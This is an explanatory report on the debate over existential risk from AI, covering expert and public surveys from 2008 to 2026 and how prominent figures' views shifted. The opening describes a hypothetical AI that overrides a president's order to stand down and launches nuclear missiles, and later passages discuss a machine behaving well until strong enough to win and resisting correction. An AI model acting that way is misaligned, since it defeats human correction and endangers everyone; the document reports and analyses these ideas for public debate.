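An article in The Conversation the same month recommended worrying about jobs, climate change and weapons of mass destruction instead of "fanciful killer AI robots". Its writer thought AI would do harm through incompetence, not malice, and gave the example of an AI in charge of American nuclear weapons that mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it takes the tremor in his voice as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. Although the example is meant to deflate the warnings, it describes the control problem without superintelligence, since the machine follows its goal, overrides the person trying to correct it and ends humanity.

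The complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms could mean that the public stops caring about those harms, or that researchers, funders and governments neglect them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first possibility in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read either nothing or five news items on one subject: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

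| What the participants rated | Effect of reading about existential risk |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, 1 to 5 | Up 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 in the first experiment; a smaller rise in the third, not significant after correction |
| How serious immediate harms would be, 1 to 10 | Down 0.42 in the second experiment, just short of significance after correction; no clear change in the third |

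The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people indifferent to bias. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, in 2024, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

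They also do not address Crawford and Calo's criticism, which was aimed at researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional version of the argument. In their account, it holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and companies steer it towards the future, and leads legislators to follow. They accept that investment has risen sharply, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. On legislation, they point to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed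 one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little about existential risk.

This is a fair reading of the evidence cited, though most of it comes from 2023 and 2024, and a handful of laws can't show what legislators would have done otherwise. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised many of the warnings. Both subjects also seem to have grown together in the earlier period. Musk gave $10 million to AI safety, but he might well not have given it to research on bias otherwise. In 2017 Crawford co-founded an institute on the social effects of AI.

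People have kept making the complaint despite the evidence against it. In a 2023 editorial, Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that demand. Crawford was right that discrimination by existing systems deserved more attention. Her evidence showed that it was a serious problem, but not that warnings about superintelligence had caused its neglect.

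### The Luddite Award

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. The name refers to English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The alarmists had come first in a public vote, and the foundation named Musk and Hawking among them. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was personally a Luddite, but argued that they had turned people against a technology that would raise productivity and wages.

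Russell replied that it was an odd definition of a Luddite that included Turing, Minsky, Musk and Gates. This rebuts the label, but Atkinson had already partly withdrawn it, and his real concern was that fear would lead to funding cuts or bad laws. Others in the field shared this concern. Horvitz's 2014 memo had listed premature anxiety as a risk to research, and Yampolskiy reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they feared its effect on funding.

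Companies spent more on AI every year from 2014 to 2018, and no large government restricted AI research over fears of superintelligence. An article in The Conversation charged that talk of an existential threat "attracts generous funding" for those who study it.

Lanier had identified overpromising as a more likely way to damage the field. When researchers fail to deliver what they promised, investors leave and careers end, as had already happened several times in what people call AI winters. Enthusiasts are mostly to blame, but a warning that superintelligence is close also implies a promise about what AI can soon do.

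Russell thought that ignoring the risks was the greater danger to AI research. He cited nuclear power, which grew much less after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He saw AI safety researchers as no more opposed to AI than engineers who work on reactor containment are to physics. This is a good answer to Atkinson if the safety work is useful and the warnings are accurate. An exaggerated warning could still do the harm that Atkinson described, even if none had done so by 2018.

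### Musk and Zuckerberg, July 2017

The best-known quarrel of the period added almost nothing to these arguments. On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Governments usually regulate after a disaster, and he wanted them to regulate AI before one. When Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked what such regulation would involve, Musk said the government should first learn more about the technology.

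Eight days later, somebody asked Mark Zuckerberg about Musk's warnings while he was answering questions in a live video. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes within five to ten years, and argued that anyone who opposed AI was opposing those benefits. On 25 July, Musk wrote on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

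Zuckerberg was talking about the next decade and Musk about an unspecified later date, so both could have been right. Musk's own company was trying to make self-driving cars, so he was not against safer cars. His proposal that officials should find out more was much milder than his language. Neither man addressed whether a machine might resist correction. Musk responded to criticism of his argument with a remark about his critic.

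Reporters covered the exchange as a feud between billionaires. Within days they were also covering a Facebook experiment in which researchers had trained two chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots drifted into a garbled shorthand because their training didn't reward them for keeping to English. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the set-up. Several newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some cited Musk's warning.

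## What surveys of experts and the public found, 2008 to 2019

Writers on both sides of the argument claimed that experts agreed with them. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher. Scott Alexander answered with a list of established researchers who took the danger seriously. Both writers chose whom to quote, so neither could show how common a view was. A survey can give a rough estimate if the people running it pick a group beforehand, ask everyone the same questions and report how many replied. Several teams tried this between 2008 and 2019, though one of the most quoted polls did not ask about danger.

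### A conference on catastrophe, 2008

In July 2008 Bostrom's institute held its conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked the participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
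|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

For all causes together, the median chance of extinction was 19%.

The participants thought an engineered pandemic was five times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone. For AI, they gave both outcomes the same probability, which suggests they expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who spoke at the conference, had made a similar argument.

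People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably think catastrophes are more likely than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many attendees replied. They left out blank answers but acknowledged that some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They called the survey informal and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

The participants disagreed about what governments should do about AI and nanotechnology, much as Joy and Yudkowsky had in 2000. Some advised against funding the technologies, and others wanted a crash programme to ensure that the right people had them.

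### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom wanted better figures for the book he was writing. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. They avoided words such as "singularity", which might have put people off, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence". They defined this as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their main questions were:

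1. By what year would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine exists, if science continues without a major disruption?
2. Assuming that it exists at some point, how likely is it that within 2 years, or 30 years, a machine will greatly surpass every human in most professions?
3. On the same assumption, how good or bad would the overall effect on humanity be in the long run? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

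They put these questions to four groups. In the table, the two middle columns give medians and the last two give means.

| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within the next 30 years | Chance that the effect is "on balance bad" | Chance that it is "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
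| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. This is the sum of the last two figures in the bottom row, and it depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers. They gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most cited authors gave it, although the two groups' dates for high-level machine intelligence were only ten years apart. The most cited authors alone put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 21%.

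Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI ones, so the most worried respondents knew who was asking. People who think the subject foolish may not reply, which would also bias the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer. Three did, and none expected high-level machine intelligence especially late, but three replies are too few to show whether non-response biased the results.

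The averages for the dates also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Only 7 people did so for the 50% date, but 28 did for the 90% date, so the published median of 2075 for the 90% date is too early to represent all respondents.

Earlier polls, which Müller and Bostrom collected, differ even more. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than fifty years, and another 50 said never. In 2009, 21 participants in a conference on AGI thought there was an even chance that a machine would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The choice of conference probably matters more than the difference between the two questions.

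The British AI pioneer Donald Michie had asked about the danger as early as 1972, in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

### Etzioni's poll and the two ways to count it

Etzioni objected that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from opinion surveys, and ran a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016. AAAI chooses its Fellows for significant and sustained contributions to the field. The message gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

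| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, in an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, the 54 Fellows who chose "more than 25 years" and the 20 who chose "never", together 74 of the 80 (92.5%), did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

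In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell instead grouped the same 54 people with the 6 who expected superintelligence within 25 years. By that count, 60 of the 80 respondents expected it to come. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni could just as easily have run the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

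Both sums are correct, and the 54 Fellows are in both majorities. They had said only that they expected superintelligence, but not before 2041. To conclude that they saw no threat, Etzioni had to assume that nobody regards a danger more than 25 years away as a threat. Russell, one of the 54, was a counterexample. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same logic, people would ignore climate change. The comparison slightly favors their side, because scientists could already measure the warming by 2016, but it does show that a danger is not harmless just because it is distant.

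The answers support alarm no more than reassurance. Fellows would have ticked "more than 25 years" whether they expected superintelligence in 2045 or in 3000, and whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it. "Inevitable" is also too strong, because Fellows had no way to express doubt. Someone who thought superintelligence only slightly more likely than not would have had to choose between giving a date and saying "never".

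As evidence of danger, Dafoe and Russell used the responses of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. More than half of those who replied had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad effect at 15% or higher. This figure is at least relevant to danger, but they do not mention that only 29 people replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. The "on balance bad" category also includes results far short of a catastrophe.

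They had better grounds for saying, as Alexander had, that the people who worried about AI were not relying on its early arrival. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that high-level machine intelligence would come later than AI scientists tended to expect, but still wanted research to start because it expected that research to take several decades.

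Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He was glad that all three of them wanted to judge statements about risk by data, and said that his article offered "unique data". He also agreed that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his question had left out danger.

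### Grace's survey of machine learning researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, and colleagues including Dafoe surveyed a larger group about both timing and harm. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they wrote in 2016 to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth of those invited, 352 people, replied.

Grace's team set a higher bar for "high-level machine intelligence" than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast was an even chance of this by 2061. The team asked some respondents a slightly different question, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their median date for an even chance was a hundred years away.

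An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones were more than fifty years apart, which suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from the wording they saw. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the gap was more than 69 years in a later round of the survey.

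Grace's team asked respondents for the probability of each of five long-run effects on humanity, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad", and 5% for "extremely bad", for which the team gave human extinction as an example. The medians add up to only 80% because each can come from a different respondent.

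Half of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, one of the main arguments for concern, was probably wrong. Another 29% thought it was probably right, and the rest put the chance at about even. But the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, and only a 20% chance that it would do so within two years. Most of them expected progress to accelerate, but less suddenly than Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's worst cases require.

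The other argument was Russell's, excerpted from his reply to Lanier on Edge. He warned that a machine may push to an extreme anything its objective leaves out. About 70% of respondents said this pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but more than 60% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

Opinion about priorities then moved closer to Russell's. In 2016, 47% of Grace's respondents wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 did. The questionnaire described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a researcher who cared only about unreliable software could agree, just as such a researcher could have agreed with the open letter of 2015.

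### How 5% became both good news and bad news

A median of 5% means that half the respondents gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less, not that researchers had calculated a 5% chance of extinction. The figure still made headlines, especially when Grace's team repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023 and again got a median of 5%.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The article presented a wide range of guesses as a joint finding. It also narrowed the survey question, which had covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

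Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, said there was no need to panic because such polls "don't have a good track record" of predicting breakthroughs, according to an article on the website Breezyscroll. The same article reports Grace's view that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. A poor track record is a reason to distrust the 5% figure, but the true figure could be higher as well as lower.

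The two reactions mostly come from different comparisons. The median respondent of 2016 thought extinction very unlikely and gave good outcomes more weight than bad ones, which shows what researchers think will probably happen. But 5% is appalling compared with the risks that people accept from other technologies. No regulator would license a reactor with a one in twenty chance of killing everyone in the nearest town, let alone everyone on Earth. The second comparison seems the better guide to whether the problem deserves research, but it assumes that respondents who wrote 5% meant it and did not just pick a small round number for something they thought hardly possible.

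The choice of average also matters. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered one version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have the same median and mean. An advocate can accurately quote the mean and a sceptic the median, but the mean depends a great deal on the most worried respondents.

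Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median estimate of 5%.

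This makes it very unlikely that committed activists produced the result. But if people who barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% figure may reflect less expertise than its use in headlines implies. It is also unknown how the other 85% would have answered.

Everyone who ran a sizeable survey asking AI researchers about harm in these years, including Bostrom, Grace and Dafoe, also had ties to the people who were warning about it. Etzioni, the one prominent sceptic to run a poll, did not ask about harm. The survey answers are still worth considering, especially as Grace's team published the wording of its questions, but a survey of harm designed with a sceptic would have been harder to dismiss.

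### What Americans thought

In January 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then both working with Bostrom's institute, published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. The polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults online for them in June 2018 and weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. Zhang and Dafoe asked how positive or negative the overall long-run effect on humanity would be of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human at each task.

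Of the respondents, 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", another 22% chose "on balance bad", and only 26% chose either of the good outcomes. The 12% is not directly comparable with the researchers' 5%, because the researchers spread their probability over all five outcomes, while each member of the public picked the one outcome he or she expected. A person who thought extinction 30% likely and a mildly good result 40% likely would have picked the good result and not been counted in the 12%.

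The American respondents leaned towards expecting a bad result, while the researchers leaned towards a good one. The public also expected the machines much sooner, with the median respondent giving a 54% chance that they would arrive by 2028. Most respondents had probably never considered the question, and the definition and list of options they were given may have influenced their answers considerably. More than four in five agreed that AI and robots need careful management. This was their most widely shared opinion, and most of the sceptics would have accepted it too.

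More recent polls appear to show far more alarm. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together they make up the majority in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Some of the rise since 2018 is surely real, but the question had changed, and the survey ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, when warnings from current and former AI company employees were widely reported. "Moderate risk" could also mean 5% to one person and 50% to another.

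### Where the surveys stand in 2026

In September 2026 AI Impacts published its fourth survey of researchers, conducted in December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the response rate was 10% and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey sample was drawn. The date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042, while the date for automating every occupation was still 2098. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power had risen from 5% in 2023 to 10%. About a third of respondents favoured faster progress over the next five years, and another third favoured slower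 progress.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers in that survey put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. About three in four did agree that the chance was at least 1%, but that does not show that the danger is their main concern. Portfolio cites a different study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

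The Forecasting Research Institute, which also surveys people with a record of accurate forecasts, deals more with timing. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question on when AI will complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median forecaster with a strong record said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The panel also estimated AI's overall impact on society. In an earlier round, the median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040. That rating describes the size of the effect, not whether it would be good or bad.

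## Who later changed position and who did not, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and late 2026, several people in this report became far more worried about AI, a few prominent sceptics remained sceptical, and some of those who had warned earliest began building AI themselves. Those who became more worried mostly changed their view of when machines would overtake people. At least two of them had already expected the result to be bad.

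### Hofstadter

In 2008 Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would come within the next couple of centuries, and thought it would be terrible if it did. In 2014 he told a meeting of about twenty Google engineers that he was "terrified". His former student Melanie Mitchell, who was there, later explained that he mainly feared that simple tricks would be enough to produce music and thinking he considered profound, rather than that machines would attack.

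By 2023 Hofstadter also feared for humanity's survival. He explained why in an interview on Amy Jo Kim's podcast, in the episode *Doug Hofstadter*. A forum post, *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & AI Risk* (2023), transcribes the passages in which he sounded most alarmed. He had met computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and had expected it to take hundreds of years to make such rigid machines think fluidly. Then computers beat champions at chess and Go, and began to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. Part of him now said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea. He thought it "certainly conceivable" that the machines would destroy humanity. If they did not, people might understand them no better than cockroaches understand people.

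Hofstadter told Kim that in the 1960s he had written a program that built sentences from randomly chosen words, so the words meant nothing. He felt he had to grant that ChatGPT's words had meaning because they matched the world consistently enough. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and admitted that ChatGPT still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that 3*n* + 1 is always odd (it is 4 when *n* is 1). He was also astonished that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could think. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that each word ChatGPT produces goes back in as input for the next, so the whole system contains a loop.

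All this is about what machines can do. It doesn't explain what goals they might have, or why people could not correct them. Hofstadter also made clear that his dates reflected his feelings. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes a different warning, that it is "a deep mistake" to treat programs with no experience outside text as reliable authorities. That danger is real even if no machine ever becomes more intelligent than people.

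### Hinton and Bengio

In the 2010s, Geoffrey Hinton played down the danger mostly by saying it was far off. According to a New Yorker article of November 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless" because governments would use it to terrorise people. He also told the magazine that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", except for a baby controlling its mother. He continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

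Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Soon afterwards he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His main reason was that identical copies of a digital network can each train on different data and then share what they have learned, which brains cannot do. The language models of the time also held far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested to him that their method of learning might be better.

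That is a good argument that digital minds could surpass people. To argue that they would be dangerous, Hinton relies on Omohundro's 2008 argument that gaining control helps with almost any goal. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Earlier that year he had explained that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave the lower figure out of respect for people who disagreed. In August 2025 he returned to the example of the baby and its mother, and proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts.

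In January 2016, Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review, in an interview headlined "Will Machines Eliminate Us?", that some people grossly overestimated researchers' progress and underestimated how much science remained to be done. In 2023 he told WNYC Studios that he had signed a letter calling for a pause because of the "unexpected and rapid rise" in the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He said he feared for democracies in the short term and saw a possible loss of control in the coming years. That July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he and others had thought decades or even centuries away, might be only years away.

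In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Pat Hayes had described a similarly unworldly, scholarly AI in his answers to LessWrong, as a reason not to worry. Bengio thinks somebody has to build such a system on purpose, because companies are trying to build AI that acts.

### Sceptics who held their ground

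Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take years, "if not a decade", which falls within Hinton's range, so his view does not depend on human-level AI being far off. He thinks that language models will not lead to it, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would pursue a different method.

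LeCun and Hinton disagree mainly about control. LeCun proposes to build a machine's basic objectives into its design, where training cannot change them, so that it can only carry out tasks people give it, within fixed limits. When Hinton suggested maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. They want a similar safeguard, but LeCun treats it as ordinary engineering, while Hinton doubts that anyone yet knows how to build it. Russell's example of the drained reservoirs suggests that Hinton has the better case, because the designers would have to think of every limit that matters in advance.

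Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about the threat to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they wanted rules that would hamper free, open-source competitors. Hinton answered that he had left Google to talk about the threat. Ng may be right about some companies, but his explanation doesn't fit Hinton, or the people who gave the same warning before the companies had anything to protect.

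Ng also tested GPT-4 by giving it a make-believe command that would start a nuclear war, telling it to reduce carbon emissions, and hinting that people cause them. Across many versions of the prompt, GPT-4 never used the command and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This is some evidence for Ernest Davis's view, in his review of Bostrom's book, that a machine could learn what people would object to before it became superintelligent. It is weak evidence against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well while it is not yet strong enough to win.

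Steven Pinker debated the subject in 2022 with Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had said in 2008 that the singularity was far off. Pinker argued that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical. The complaint about circularity is fair, but Chalmers had already restated the argument to require only particular abilities, such as programming.

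#### Brooks's scorecard

Of the sceptics, Rodney Brooks has made his views the easiest to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has promised to grade it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that the forecasts have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that papers about it already existed in 2018. Language models fit both conditions, though he says he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

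Brooks is critical of how much people trust language models. He writes that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt some software to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist. He expects useful systems to need a great deal of machinery to keep them "boxed in". This box would guard against made-up answers, whereas Vinge and Yudkowsky had imagined one to stop a machine from escaping.

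Brooks argues more generally that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. In an August 2026 post, he writes that a technology needs decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to reshape the world's economy.

His record deserves respect, but it is a weaker test than it looks. Most of his forecasts say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they succeed whenever progress is slow. He also decides what counts, and he doesn't regard Waymo's taxis as truly driverless, for instance, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. The remaining forecasts are mostly about physical machines, so a program that worked entirely through computers could become very dangerous without affecting his score.

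### Musk, Altman, Gates and Yudkowsky

Elon Musk registered his company xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter that he and Bengio signed. That July he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. His plan for safety was to build a "maximally curious" machine, which he said would spare humanity because a world with people in it is more interesting. Curiosity is a poor safeguard, since scientists are curious about mice and still experiment on them. Chalmers had warned in 2010 about machines that value scientific progress but not human existence. In July 2025 Musk told viewers of a product launch that AI would probably turn out well, but that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

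Sam Altman's view of regulation changed more than Musk's. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, which was close to what he had proposed in 2015. When a senator read him his earlier warning about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, Altman responded by discussing jobs. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

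In June 2025 Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that the takeoff had started and was less strange than people had expected. He used "singularity" more in Kurzweil's sense than in Vinge's. He still listed the control problem as the first thing to solve. His fear may well be as sincere as it was in 2015, but he now leads a company that would have to obey the rules he once wanted.

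Bill Gates changed his position less, partly because he had not said much about the subject before. In March 2023 he wrote that machines might one day run out of control, but that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought that substantially closer. That May he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July he argued in an essay that the risks of AI were real but manageable, and wrote mostly about nearer problems such as faked videos, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

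Eliezer Yudkowsky went furthest in the other direction. In 2000 he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and evade any regulation that stood in the way. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. His institute turned from mathematics to public campaigning, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

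Yudkowsky's argument had hardly changed since 2008, but he had given up hope that his own side would solve the control problem in time. Shane Legg had correctly warned him in 2008 that a small safety-first group would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky's new position is close to Bill Joy's relinquishment, which he had once hoped to make unnecessary.

### From a pause to a proposed ban

The public statements of these years involved many of the same people as the earlier warnings and repeated some of the same wording. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted one of the institute's 2017 Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with matching care and resources. Russell, Tallinn, Wozniak and Musk signed it, but no major laboratory paused.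 Bengio stressed to WNYC Studios that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research.

The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May 2023, from a newer organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Gates, Russell, Chalmers and Tallinn, who had all taken the danger seriously by 2015, and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. Hinton and Bengio were the important additions, because sceptics could no longer say that the warnings came from people who had never built an AI system.

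The 2023 statement was far blunter than the 2015 open letter, which mentioned only "potential pitfalls". But the 2023 statement contained no argument or remedy, and people who agreed about the risk of extinction could still disagree about everything else. Several signers continued building the technology after signing.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

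This is relinquishment again, but with a definite target, which Joy never gave for AI. Moravec had objected to Joy that nobody could enforce a ban on work that small groups could do with ordinary materials. That objection is weaker for large language models because, as Brooks notes, training a new one costs billions of dollars and requires enormous data centres and amounts of electricity. Inspectors could detect facilities and power use on that scale. Moravec's objection would apply again if researchers learned to do the same work cheaply.

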